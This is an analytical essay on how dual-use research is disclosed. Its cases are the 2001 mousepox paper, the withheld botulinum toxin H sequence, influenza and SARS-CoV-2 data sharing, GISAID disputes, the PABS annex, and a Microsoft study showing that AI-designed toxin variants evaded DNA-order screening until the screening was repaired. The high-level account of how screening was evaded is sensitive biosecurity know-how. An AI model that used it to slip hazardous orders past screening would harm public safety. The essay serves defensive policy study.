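In 2001, ten years before the H5N1 dispute, an Australian team published in full a method for making mousepox, a relative of smallpox, deadlier. In 2013 a Californian team announced a botulinum toxin that no antitoxin seemed to stop, but withheld its genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues consider the mousepox result more dangerous, which would mean that scientists were more cautious with the less dangerous finding. At worst, the mousepox result could contribute to the release of a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus, which would threaten civilisation, so publishing it needed a stronger justification. The toxin could at worst become a new terrorist weapon, and only in the hands of people with considerable skill.

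### Mousepox, 2001

Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, working in Canberra, wanted to control mice because each mouse plague costs Australian grain farmers about $75 million. They altered the mousepox virus, which is harmless to people, so that infected mice would become immune to their own eggs and stop breeding. This worked in one strain of mice but failed in two others, so they added a gene they expected to strengthen the immune response against the eggs. According to *Designer Bugs* (Cohen, 2002), in January 1998 they injected ten mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox with the new virus, and all ten were dead by the end of the month. The added gene had suppressed the part of the immune system that fights viruses. In November, Jackson found that the altered virus also killed 60 per cent of vaccinated mice.

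Two committees had reviewed the proposal before the work began. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had told them that a lethal virus was possible but unlikely, and neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment. As with H5N1 later, people began to discuss misuse only after the result existed.

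Jackson and Ramshaw then asked several people whether to publish, including the smallpox experts Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the work. The head of CSIRO, the national research agency that employed Jackson, contacted the government, which had no objection because the experiment did not violate the Biological Weapons Convention. This was a weak test of whether to publish, because the treaty permits work with a peaceful purpose whatever its results might enable. Lewis and colleagues report that the government also had a better reason. It feared that another group might add a similar gene to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the product could be. Jackson gave much the same explanation in *Killer virus*, Nowak's New Scientist report of January 2001. He wanted to warn the public that the technology existed, and other scientists that it was not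 very difficult to make a severe organism by accident.

This argument concerns honest researchers who might cause an accident, and they needed only a warning. In principle the journal could have printed the warning without the method, but the two were hard to separate here because a useful warning had to indicate what kind of gene to avoid. Redaction would also have come late because, according to Jackson, four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a rabbit virus.

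Some critics thought that information about making smallpox worse could only endanger society. Another group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable, and that Jackson and Ramshaw should therefore never have tried the experiment. If the result was predictable, the paper mainly helped unskilled attackers, especially once the press had explained it. Nowak's article appeared a month before the paper and discussed the implications for smallpox at length. Cohen describes a "media storm" that distorted many of the details. Redacting the paper would not have prevented this publicity.

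Supporters of publication also credit it with encouraging work on smallpox drugs. A vaccine trains the immune system in advance, so a virus that disables the immune response can defeat it, whereas a drug that attacks the virus directly may still work. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet germ-warfare programme, told Nowak that genetic engineering could overcome any vaccine. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist who had led a study of engineered weapons for the US government, told Cohen that the Australians had on balance "done us a service". Lewis and colleagues say that some experts agreed, because the paper prompted efforts to develop smallpox drugs. They cite a 2011 study of antiviral treatment in animals infected with a virus altered in the same way.

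That study shows that at least one group of defenders used the finding. The paper's effect on smallpox drug research in general is harder to judge, because the anthrax letters in the United States later in 2001 gave governments another strong reason to pay for biological defence. Some of the drug research would probably have happened without the paper.

### Botulinum toxin H, 2013

Botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce, is one of the most poisonous substances known. Scientists had identified seven types, A to G, and the US government stockpiles an antitoxin against all of them. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, type H, in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. The bacterium that made it came from a sample from a baby with botulism, and also made type B. When the team tested the available antitoxins,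 none neutralised type H.

The journal normally required authors to deposit gene sequences in a public database. It waived the rule because someone might use the sequence to make a toxin that had no treatment, and it planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* that they knew of no earlier redaction in the life sciences on security grounds. The six authors included Paul Keim, Michael Osterholm and David Relman, who had all taken part in the H5N1 decisions, and they praised the journal for doing what their board had been unable to arrange. But according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin*, they also asked how responsible scientists would get the missing data, which scientists would qualify, and when the withholding would end.

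Nobody had settled these questions before publication. The journal's editors expected Arnon to share the strain and the data with reputable scientists, but had made no arrangement to ensure that he did. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that he refused scientists who asked for the sequence. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School in Germany asked several times, by email and at a conference. He said that Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin, which he took to mean that scientists in Iran might use the information to make a weapon. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone posed any threat. He would have accepted part of it, because without it laboratories outside California could not recognise a patient poisoned by the new toxin. Arnon also refused Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had studied botulinum toxins for thirty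 years and whose laboratory already worked under strict federal security rules.

*Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (Johnson, 2014), a letter to the journal, questioned the published results. Johnson pointed out that when a bacterium produces two toxins, it is very hard to tell which one killed a mouse, and he asked whether anyone had checked that the antitoxins worked. He also noticed that some combinations of antitoxins had protected the mice, and concluded that the "new" toxin was mainly a hybrid of types A and F. He was largely right about its structure, but he could not test his explanation without the strain or the sequence. The California department chose not to reply.

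It was also unclear who had decided to withhold the sequence. The journal's editorial gave the impression that a government committee had reviewed the papers and approved the redaction, and the California department told reporters that federal agencies had wanted it. George Korch, a senior official at the US health department, denied this in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014), stating that the government had neither seen the manuscripts nor recommended withholding the sequence. The California department admitted its mistake, and one of the journal's editors told NPR that the plan had been Arnon's. An outside scientist who believed the first account would have had little reason to challenge the redaction, since officials with secret intelligence might have known something the critics did not.

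Arnon also worried that anyone could demand the sequence under California's public records law. During the H5N1 dispute, the NIH had the same fear about public records laws abroad. Arnon's team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives. NPR later used the California law to obtain emails in which federal officials complained that he would not share the strain.

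### The antitoxin works, with a qualification

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) finally received the strain in January 2014. It tested the toxin in mice and, with the University of Wisconsin, in nerve cell cultures. The stockpiled antitoxin neutralised it. Robert Tauxe of the CDC said in NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) that the toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types and posed no new threat. The full study appeared in June 2015. CIDRAP reported at the time that its first author, Susan Maslanka, guessed that the Californian team had used an older military antitoxin that might have lost some strength.

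Tauxe's reassurance went slightly too far. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019) noted that neutralising the new toxin takes about 500 times as much of the stockpiled antitoxin as neutralising ordinary type A, and calculated that one vial might not be enough for some patients. Arnon co-wrote the paper and had an interest in showing that his original concern was reasonable, but an independent review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, gives a similar range, from 20 to more than 500 times, depending on the antitoxin. Existing antitoxins could stop the toxin, contrary to what the Californian team had said, but the team was right that it was unusually hard to stop. Doctors need to know both facts, which came from tests that other laboratories could do only after they had the material.

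### How long the error lasted, and why

It is tempting to conclude that the journal's redaction kept the error alive. The dates support a narrower conclusion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The CDC first asks California for the strain |
| May 2012 | Several federal agencies ask for it at a meeting with Arnon |
| October 2013 | The two papers appear without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
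| December 2014 | Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration publish the sequence, and the CDC says the antitoxin works |
| June 2015 | The CDC and Wisconsin publish their full study |

The CDC waited at least two years for the strain and then needed about eleven months to reach a result it could announce. If it had received the strain in 2011 and worked at the same pace, it would have had a result by the end of 2012, almost a year before the papers appeared. The journal could then have printed the sequence with no dangerous gap in treatment. Most of the avoidable delay therefore came from the refusal to share a sample, before the journal had redacted anything.

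Releasing the sequence did not correct the error either. The Food and Drug Administration's scientists already knew of the CDC's early results when they published the sequence, and Maslanka said those results made it less risky to release. The Californian team had the full sequence from the start and still believed the antitoxins would fail. A sequence can suggest that a toxin is a hybrid, but someone has to mix the toxin with the antitoxin to find out whether the treatment works.

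Still, the redaction did some harm. Johnson told NPR that with the genetic material his laboratory could have made and purified the toxin, so an open sequence might have let him begin in October 2013 without waiting for California. This would have saved at most the fourteen months until December 2014, and probably less, since the work would have taken time. Rummel's complaint about diagnosis is stronger, because a laboratory abroad could have used even a partial sequence immediately. He eventually got access. *Draft genome sequence of bivalent Clostridium botulinum strain IBCA10-7060*, by Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, released the sequence and lists him as a coauthor.

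The alternative to redaction was to delay the papers. One of the journal's reviewers recommended waiting a year or two, until someone had developed a treatment, and then publishing everything. Fouchier, whose own H5N1 paper had been through a similar dispute, also told Branswell that the team could have waited. But a delay would have left Johnson and Rummel unaware that there was anything to check. The California department argued in Scientific American that even partial publication would speed work on an antitoxin, because many partners had to take part, but its plan was flawed because those partners also needed the toxin.

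AI testers can run into the same difficulty. If they announce that no safeguard stops a certain attack but withhold the attack, other researchers need access to the model before they can check the claim. A few of those researchers can be given access and the details of the attack without anyone publishing it.

Keim reached a similar view of the toxin case in a commentary published with the 2015 study. CIDRAP reports that he still approved of publishing without the sequence, which had warned people of a danger without giving attackers the means to exploit it. He also approved of sending the strain only to federally vetted laboratories, but thought that California should have done so earlier, perhaps before publication. He objected to withholding the sequence from everyone, arguing that researchers could have received it under confidential agreements, as hospitals and banks already handle sensitive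 data. To prevent abuse by academic rivals, he proposed that a third party with no stake in the research hold the data, or that a fixed date force its release. With these proposals, he answered the questions that he and his co-authors had asked in 2013. An outside holder seems more important than a release date, because a date set for 2015 would not have helped the CDC in 2011.

The department replied that such discoveries were unusual for it and that it had proceeded carefully because there was "no immediate threat". But the threat could look remote only if the toxin was unlikely to reach anyone soon, and the sequence was redacted because nobody could treat the toxin's victims. Lewis and colleagues conclude that excessive caution about information can make the risk harder to assess.

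### Screening 52,713 preprints

Experts spent months on each of these cases. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how often similar questions arise. They collected 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists share preprints (papers that no journal has yet reviewed). A keyword search based on American and international control lists picked out 2,361 of them, or 4.5 per cent. The researchers then took the most recent 1,000 of these and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025, score each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered types of dual-use research, three covered work on pandemic pathogens, and five covered operational detail, such as production methods. The model scored every paper three times, and the researchers flagged those that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

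They flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers scored. If the same share held for all the papers that passed the keyword search, about 550 would be flagged, roughly 1 per cent of the whole collection and about five a week from a single website. No panel could give five papers a week the scrutiny that the two H5N1 papers received. Only 13 of the 1,000 scored high in all three groups of criteria. A small expert panel could manage the 15 or so a year that this rate implies, but nobody knows whether those would be the right ones to review.

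Sharma and colleagues say that a flag does not mean a paper is dangerous, and they did not have experts check the scores on a large scale. They did show that the system can distinguish research on dangerous agents from other research. Papers that had passed the keyword search scored 1.16 on average, against 0.02 for 500 biology preprints that had not and 0.001 for 500 papers from a general science server. This is easier than what an editor needs to do, which is to distinguish harmful papers on dangerous agents from harmless ones.

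They also measured whether the model agreed with itself across the three runs, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The usual standard for reliable conclusions is 0.80, with 0.67 as the minimum for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 did not reach 0.80 on any criterion and reached 0.67 on eight of the 17. It did worst on some of the operational details, which anyone deciding what to redact would most need to judge reliably. For whether an abstract reveals ways to obtain a dangerous agent, its value was 0.33. A second model gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's, so the number of flagged papers depends heavily on which model does the scoring. Newer models may be more consistent, but that alone would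 not show that their scores were right.

The system might have missed the mousepox paper. Its published keyword list includes smallpox and several animal poxviruses but not mousepox, so it would have flagged the paper only if the abstract contained another listed term. The botulinum papers would almost certainly have reached the second stage, but the model could not have detected that their statement that existing antitoxins did not work was wrong. Automated screening could help an editor decide which papers to send to an expert, but the decision on type H depended on a test with mice and antitoxin that no one outside California had yet been able to do.

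## Influenza samples and virus sequences: what stops when countries stop sharing

Influenza surveillance depends on laboratories in more than a hundred countries sending viruses abroad every year, whereas the botulinum dispute was over a single strain within one country. Indonesia stopped sending viruses in December 2006 because it wanted vaccines in return, not because it was worried about misuse. But defenders lose the same things whatever a country's reason for withholding its findings.

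### What shared viruses are for

Influenza viruses change faster than many others, so old samples soon become a poor guide to the viruses now circulating. The WHO has coordinated a surveillance network since 1952. *Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland-Merrett, 2017) reports that about 140 national centres in the network send viruses to a few specialised laboratories, which analyse and compare them.

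Comparing samples from different countries can give early warning, because a change that looks unimportant in one country's samples may turn out to be spreading through several. It also helps the WHO recommend, twice a year, which strains manufacturers should put in the seasonal vaccine. Diagnostic tests depend on sharing too, because a test detects particular features of a virus, and its makers cannot be sure that it works on a local strain they have never received. Sharing therefore gives wider coverage than any single country could get by testing its own patients more thoroughly.

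### Indonesia's refusal

Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 between July 2005 and December 2007, more than any other country, and 81 per cent of the patients died (Hong, 2018, *Viral Sovereignty*). Indonesia stopped sending samples to the WHO on 20 December 2006.

*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) links Indonesia's decision to stop sharing samples to reports that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied. The WHO also acknowledged that people had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that sent them. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave away viruses that companies in rich countries turned into products the suppliers could not afford. An official quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential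 Weakness In Global System* (2007) said that a country like his had no guarantee of getting any vaccine. Scientists in poorer countries also objected to foreign colleagues presenting analyses of their samples at conferences without telling them or naming them as authors.

No treaty clearly obliged Indonesia to share virus samples. For decades, countries had shared them through the WHO's network by custom. New International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007, required countries to give the WHO "public health information" about dangerous outbreaks. The United States held that this included virus samples, but others could argue that a sample is physical material rather than information. Indonesia relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over their biological resources. Fidler found this unconvincing because the convention is meant to help countries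 conserve and profit from those resources, whereas everyone wanted to get rid of bird flu.

Without Indonesia's samples, the WHO could no longer fully track how H5N1 was changing in the country with the most human cases. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* reports that Indonesia withheld samples for most of 2007 and resumed some sharing that September. No pandemic began in the meantime, so the harm is hard to measure.

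The refusal forced the WHO's members to negotiate. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered six countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards making and stockpiling vaccines, but this did not end the dispute. In May the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, asked for a vaccine stockpile and new terms for sharing viruses. The members had still not agreed on those terms when H1N1 influenza spread around the world in 2009. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* recounts how the pandemic revived the argument over who would get vaccines.

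### The bargain of 2011

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries agreed to promptly send the WHO's network influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine maker that receives these viruses signs a contract and chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO, reserving at least 10 per cent at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay towards its costs every year.

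Krishnamurthy and Herder (2013), in *Justice in Global Pandemic Influenza Preparedness*, trace this agreement to Indonesia's refusal and assess it by the values of contribution, ownership and reciprocity. Reciprocity here means that those who supply viruses get something in return. A country that supplies a finding about an AI model might likewise ask to see what other countries' testers have found.

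People's Health Movement (2018), a campaigning network, cites a judgement that the framework's first five years were a "success story". But there was no influenza pandemic in those years, and there has not been one since. The real test will come in a pandemic, when a government has to let a local factory ship a tenth of its vaccine abroad while the country's own citizens are waiting for doses.

The bargain also has two weak points. First, a country can demand something in return for a virus only while others cannot easily get it elsewhere. In 2016, Brazilian law held up access to samples of Zika, a mosquito-borne virus, while it was spreading in Brazil. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, the virus then reached Puerto Rico, where the CDC could easily obtain it, and there was no longer any point in negotiating with Brazil. Second, the framework's contracts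 cover physical viruses, so a company that works from a published genetic sequence does not have to sign one.

### The first SARS-CoV-2 sequence

In January 2020 defenders showed how much they could do with only a virus's genetic sequence. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced the new coronavirus by 5 January, but the Chinese government had told laboratories not to publish about it without permission. On 10 January Edward Holmes, a colleague of Zhang's in Australia, posted the sequence on a public website.

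On 13 January the WHO published instructions for a test that scientists at the Charité hospital in Berlin had designed. The same day, the American company Moderna and the NIH settled the design of their vaccine. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, 66 days after the sequence was released. *Pathogen Sharing* (Fletcher, 2023) gives the same figure for the time to the start of vaccine production. Regulators approved the first vaccines before the end of the year.

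Neither coronavirus team needed a sample from Wuhan, whereas the botulinum researchers needed the toxin itself. The coronavirus teams also had a head start, because the Berlin group knew the related SARS virus well and the NIH had already worked on vaccines against another coronavirus. Because these defenders were so well prepared, the few days between decoding the virus and publishing the sequence were a real loss. Yet the Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the sequence was released.

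### Omicron and the travel bans

Scientists in southern Africa also found that prompt reporting could harm their countries. In November 2021 laboratories in Botswana and South Africa noticed a coronavirus variant with unusually many mutations, and South Africa announced it on the 25th. Within a day Britain had banned flights from six countries in the region. The WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and the European Union, the United States and many others imposed their own travel restrictions.

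South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the travel bans punished the country for being good at detecting variants. The bans also came too late to keep Omicron out, since Dutch health officials later found it in a sample from 19 November, six days before South Africa announced the variant. South African scientists warned that the loss of flights was delaying the chemicals they needed to sequence more viruses, so the bans threatened the work that had detected Omicron. Britain took the last African countries off its red list in mid-December, and the United States lifted its ban at the end of the month.

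The governments that imposed the bans wanted to gain time, and may have gained a little. But any health ministry that finds the next variant will remember what happened to South Africa. Elbe and Buckland-Merrett had already listed fear of economic damage among the reasons governments hold back virus data. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a successfully concealed outbreak leaves little evidence. A national institute that reports a serious fault in its own country's AI model could face the same problem if other governments ban the model without testing their own.

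### GISAID and the control of access

In the early 2000s the main collection of influenza sequences was at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Several countries with H5N1 did not want others to see their data without permission, so the collection's managers created a password-protected section for a small group of scientists. Researchers outside the group resented this tiered access because they could not properly compare their own viruses with the rest. In 2006 Los Alamos offered access to Ilaria Capua, an Italian scientist who had received the first bird flu sample from Africa, if she contributed her sequence. She refused and put the sequence in GenBank, a public archive that anyone can use anonymously.

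GISAID, a database launched in May 2008, makes data available to anyone who accepts its conditions. Peter Bogner, a studio executive who knew about licensing films and television, paid for most of it and helped develop its terms. Anyone who proves their identity can register, whether or not they are a scientist. Users promise to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, to try to work with them, and not to pass the data to anyone unregistered. Companies may develop products from the data, and contributors keep any rights they have in it.

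These conditions seem to have increased sharing. Indonesia agreed to share its bird flu data in the month GISAID opened. By March 2021, GISAID held more than 700,000 coronavirus genomes from over 160 countries (Wadman, 2021, *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*). Identifying users also helps biosecurity because it creates a record of who has access to a dangerous sequence.

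But an organisation that checks its users can also shut them out. In March 2023 a group of scientists analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market where many of the first known COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. GISAID (2023) told them by email that it had suspended their access while it investigated complaints about their use of "certain data". On 1 October 2025, GISAID stopped updating the data file it provided to Nextstrain, a free service that tracks how viruses evolve. Bedford and Neher, who lead Nextstrain, wrote in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) that GISAID had cited limited resources. Two other public trackers of coronavirus variants also lost their data feeds that year. In February 2026 Nextstrain's evolutionary trees based on GISAID data were still not being updated, and Bedford and Neher wrote in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination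 of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026) that they no longer expected the feed to return. Nextstrain's other trees, built from open archives, continued with less geographical coverage because many countries submit mainly to GISAID.

GISAID gives a different account in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026). It says that it ended four special feeds and that the people affected could still use the database like anyone else. According to GISAID, one of them had shared a login with others. Another had promised to show only summaries but had built a site where people could anonymously download details of more than 17 million viruses. If this is accurate, it was a serious breach, because laboratories had contributed their data on condition that users identified themselves. It also shows how easily a single recipient can undo tiered access.

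GISAID complained only that hardly anyone downloaded the data packages Nextstrain prepared, and it offered to run the analyses itself. Bedford and Neher answered that the packages had always been a by-product, and that they revise their methods too often for someone else to run them.

Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, since GISAID investigates the complaints and its own Compliance Board hears the appeals. GISAID is roughly the kind of outside holder that Keim wanted for the toxin data. The disputes suggest that such a holder also needs published rules for cutting off access and an independent body to hear appeals. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025) proposes that the WHO run its own database. It points out that the open archives are an imperfect substitute, because they allow anonymous downloads and the governments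 that run them could block access during a political dispute.

### The unfinished annex

Countries are now negotiating access and reciprocity together, for all pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left the rules on sharing pathogens to an annex. PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains that the agreement opens for signature only once the Assembly adopts the annex. At least 60 countries must then join before it takes effect, according to Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and received another year. After a two-week meeting in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

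*Pandemic Agreement on Hold* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports that about 100 low- and middle-income countries want guaranteed access to vaccines, tests and treatments in return for rapid sharing. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) compares the competing designs that two groups put forward in July 2026.

Under the African countries' "federated" model, each country or region keeps its own samples and data. A registered user sends a query, the analysis runs where the data are, and only the results leave. Manufacturers must also sign a contract with the WHO to donate 10 per cent of their products and supply another 10 per cent at cost. Critics fear that having to send queries to where the data are held would slow research. According to the proposal, a European network for human genetic data already works in a similar way across 22 countries and can reply within about 5 to 30 minutes. That is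 fast enough for a defined question, but Nextstrain's objection applies here too, because researchers who are still working out what to ask usually need the data themselves.

The European Union's "hybrid" model allows for the many databases through which scientists already share sequences, and sets different obligations for different users. Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the EU and other industrialised countries worry that companies and scientists might avoid the system altogether if binding contracts applied in full from the earliest stage of research. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, objects that the hybrid model would let people obtain sequences anonymously and owe nothing for them.

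The campaign group Knowledge Ecology International would separate the two issues. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that access to a virus gives a country little leverage when companies can find the virus elsewhere, and that conditions on data hinder the research everyone needs. He proposes that governments enforce benefit-sharing when a company applies to sell its product, so regulators would not have to prove which sequence the company had used.

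The Zika and coronavirus cases support Love's argument about leverage. But his plan relies on governments with large markets to enforce the rules against their own manufacturers, and poorer countries have little reason to expect that they will. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Pakistan, speaking for its region at the November talks, as saying that "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." Pakistan also said that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for lawful access that countries can trace.

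The negotiators have not settled whether the annex will cover influenza. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a draft that leaves the question open. If the negotiators exclude influenza, the 2011 framework will still govern influenza viruses, and a company that works only from a sequence will continue to owe nothing under the framework's contracts.

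## A flaw in DNA-order screening: repair first, then controlled access to the data

A scientist who has a genetic sequence still needs physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from companies that make it to order. Since about 2010, many of these companies have checked both the customer and the order. Their screening software compares each ordered sequence with known dangerous ones and flags close matches. In autumn 2023, two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found that AI tools for designing proteins could weaken this check. They told the companies first and published in *Science* two years later. They left the most hazardous data with a separate organisation, which decides who may see it. The US advisory board had wanted this kind of controlled access for the H5N1 papers in 2012 but could not get it.

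### The study and the repair

Proteins carry out most functions in living cells, and a few are powerful toxins. Cells make proteins from instructions in DNA, so a scientist who has designed a protein on a computer normally begins by ordering the DNA that encodes it. Screening these orders works because dangerous proteins usually resemble ones known from nature. But design tools can propose proteins that the screening software does not recognize and that might still function the same way.

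Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity at the University of Washington. He and Wittmann used freely available tools to generate thousands of variants of one well-known toxin on a computer. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, screened the variants and did not detect them. The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the number of companies at four and reports that virtually all the variants passed.

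Testing one toxin could not show whether a repair would work for others. James Diggans of Twist and Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, helped extend the list to 72 proteins: 62 toxins, chosen mainly because they were under export controls, and 10 proteins from viruses. The team generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each, and predicted the shapes of roughly 70,000 proteins in all. Since a protein's shape largely determines what it does, the researchers scored each variant on how closely its predicted shape matched the original's and on the software's confidence in that prediction. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work, so they were the most important ones for screening to catch.

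Before the repair, some screening programs performed better than others. Wittmann said in a Microsoft podcast that in some cases a program flagged barely any of the high-scoring variants. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* in December 2024 that after the repair the programs caught 97 per cent of these variants on average.

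That figure is an average over several programs, so a supplier with a weaker program has less protection. It also leaves out variants that scored poorly, some of which might work despite the prediction. And about 3 per cent of the most plausible variants still got through.

The repaired software still checks for resemblance to something known. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that screening against lists will miss future AI-generated sequences that match no known agent. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author of the study, thinks the repair worked because design tools still mostly stay close to natural proteins, but she said "the clock is ticking down" as newer tools get better at designing a protein for a chosen function.

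Nobody made any of the variants, so the study could not show whether any were toxic. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Diggans pointed out that researchers cannot manufacture such proteins to see whether they make good weapons. This leaves a lot of room for opinion about how dangerous a finding is.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) avoided part of the problem by redesigning harmless proteins and testing those in a laboratory. They found that a variant could have the right predicted shape and still not work. They concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped screening. The flaw was therefore probably less dangerous than the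 first results had suggested. But this conclusion will soon be out of date, because design tools keep improving. Diggans would like someone to repeat the Microsoft study every six months, since its tools were already two years old when the paper came out.

### Who learned of the flaw, and when

| Date | Who learned of it | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | The first suppliers | The variants of one toxin, to test their screening |
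| October 2023 onwards | Some workshop participants and a few trusted contacts, including US officials | A paper on the first test |
| Up to July 2024 | Invited specialists, including makers of screening software | What they needed to build and test the repair |
| July 2024 | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body | An account of the flaw, details of the repair and directions to the updated software |
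| December 2024 | The public | A preprint with many details missing |
| October 2025 | The public | The *Science* paper, with more detail and a way to apply for the rest |

The Tech reports that Greg McKelvey, then a White House biosecurity official, brought a copy of the paper to the workshop and told its authors that they probably should not distribute it. The team consulted Microsoft's security staff and adopted the software industry's practice of delayed release.

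Beal asked early on whom the team could safely tell. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well be told, because keeping it secret from them would gain nothing. This is the usual argument about rediscovery, applied to individuals, for whom it is easier to judge than for attackers in general. This test covers only skill, though, and the team also relied on knowing the people it approached.

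Wittmann recalled that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. He seems to have meant a fix for the first toxin, because the team then had to find out whether it worked for other proteins. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the confidential work on tests and repairs lasted ten months. During that time, most suppliers did not know their screening had a weakness, so they would have had no warning if an attacker had found it independently.

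The consortium had more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries when the *Science* paper appeared. Many compete with one another, but they share their methods for preventing misuse. Diggans, who chairs the consortium, said that members were grateful that news of the flaw came with a ready-made solution. A supplier abroad could protect itself by installing the update, without seeing the hazardous variants. This made the repair much easier to share across borders than the H5N1 methods or the botulinum strain, which defenders needed to have themselves.

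Publication took another fifteen months. Microsoft says it waited until companies had widely adopted the repair, but Wittmann said most of the delay came from deciding what to publish. The team had written its first paper within a month and then spent between a year and a half and two years on that decision. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full disclosure so that others could build on the work, while others wanted the team to withhold anything that might help an attacker.

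Diggans told the National Academies workshop that the most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since every reviewer had something close to a veto. He wanted agreed categories of information hazard so that reviewers could at least argue about the same thing. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops protein models, had an easier time with his reviewers, who reached agreement after the company asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. The two companies were reviewing different things, but the instruction is easy to try.

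The peer reviewers at *Science* then asked for some of the details that the team had withheld. The team reassessed each item by asking whether publishing it would change the risk, given what an attacker could already do with public tools, and restored much of the information to the paper. They proposed controlled access for the rest, and the journal accepted. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The journal that printed the botulinum papers in 2013 had accepted a redaction without any system for sharing what was missing.

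### How IBBIS controls access

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is a non-profit organisation that works on safeguards for biotechnology, including DNA screening. NTI, an American organisation concerned with nuclear and biological threats, found philanthropic donors for its initial costs. IBBIS holds three tiers of material from the study:

- the variant sequences;
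- the sequences together with a record of whether the software flagged them;
- the code, which other scientists would need to reproduce the study or build better screening.

Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said that each of these might make an attacker's work somewhat easier, though she did not claim that publishing them would enable a flood of attacks. The paper itself gives the headline result and the test design. The withheld tiers are roughly equivalent to a red-teaming finding's test questions, specific weakness and elicitation method.

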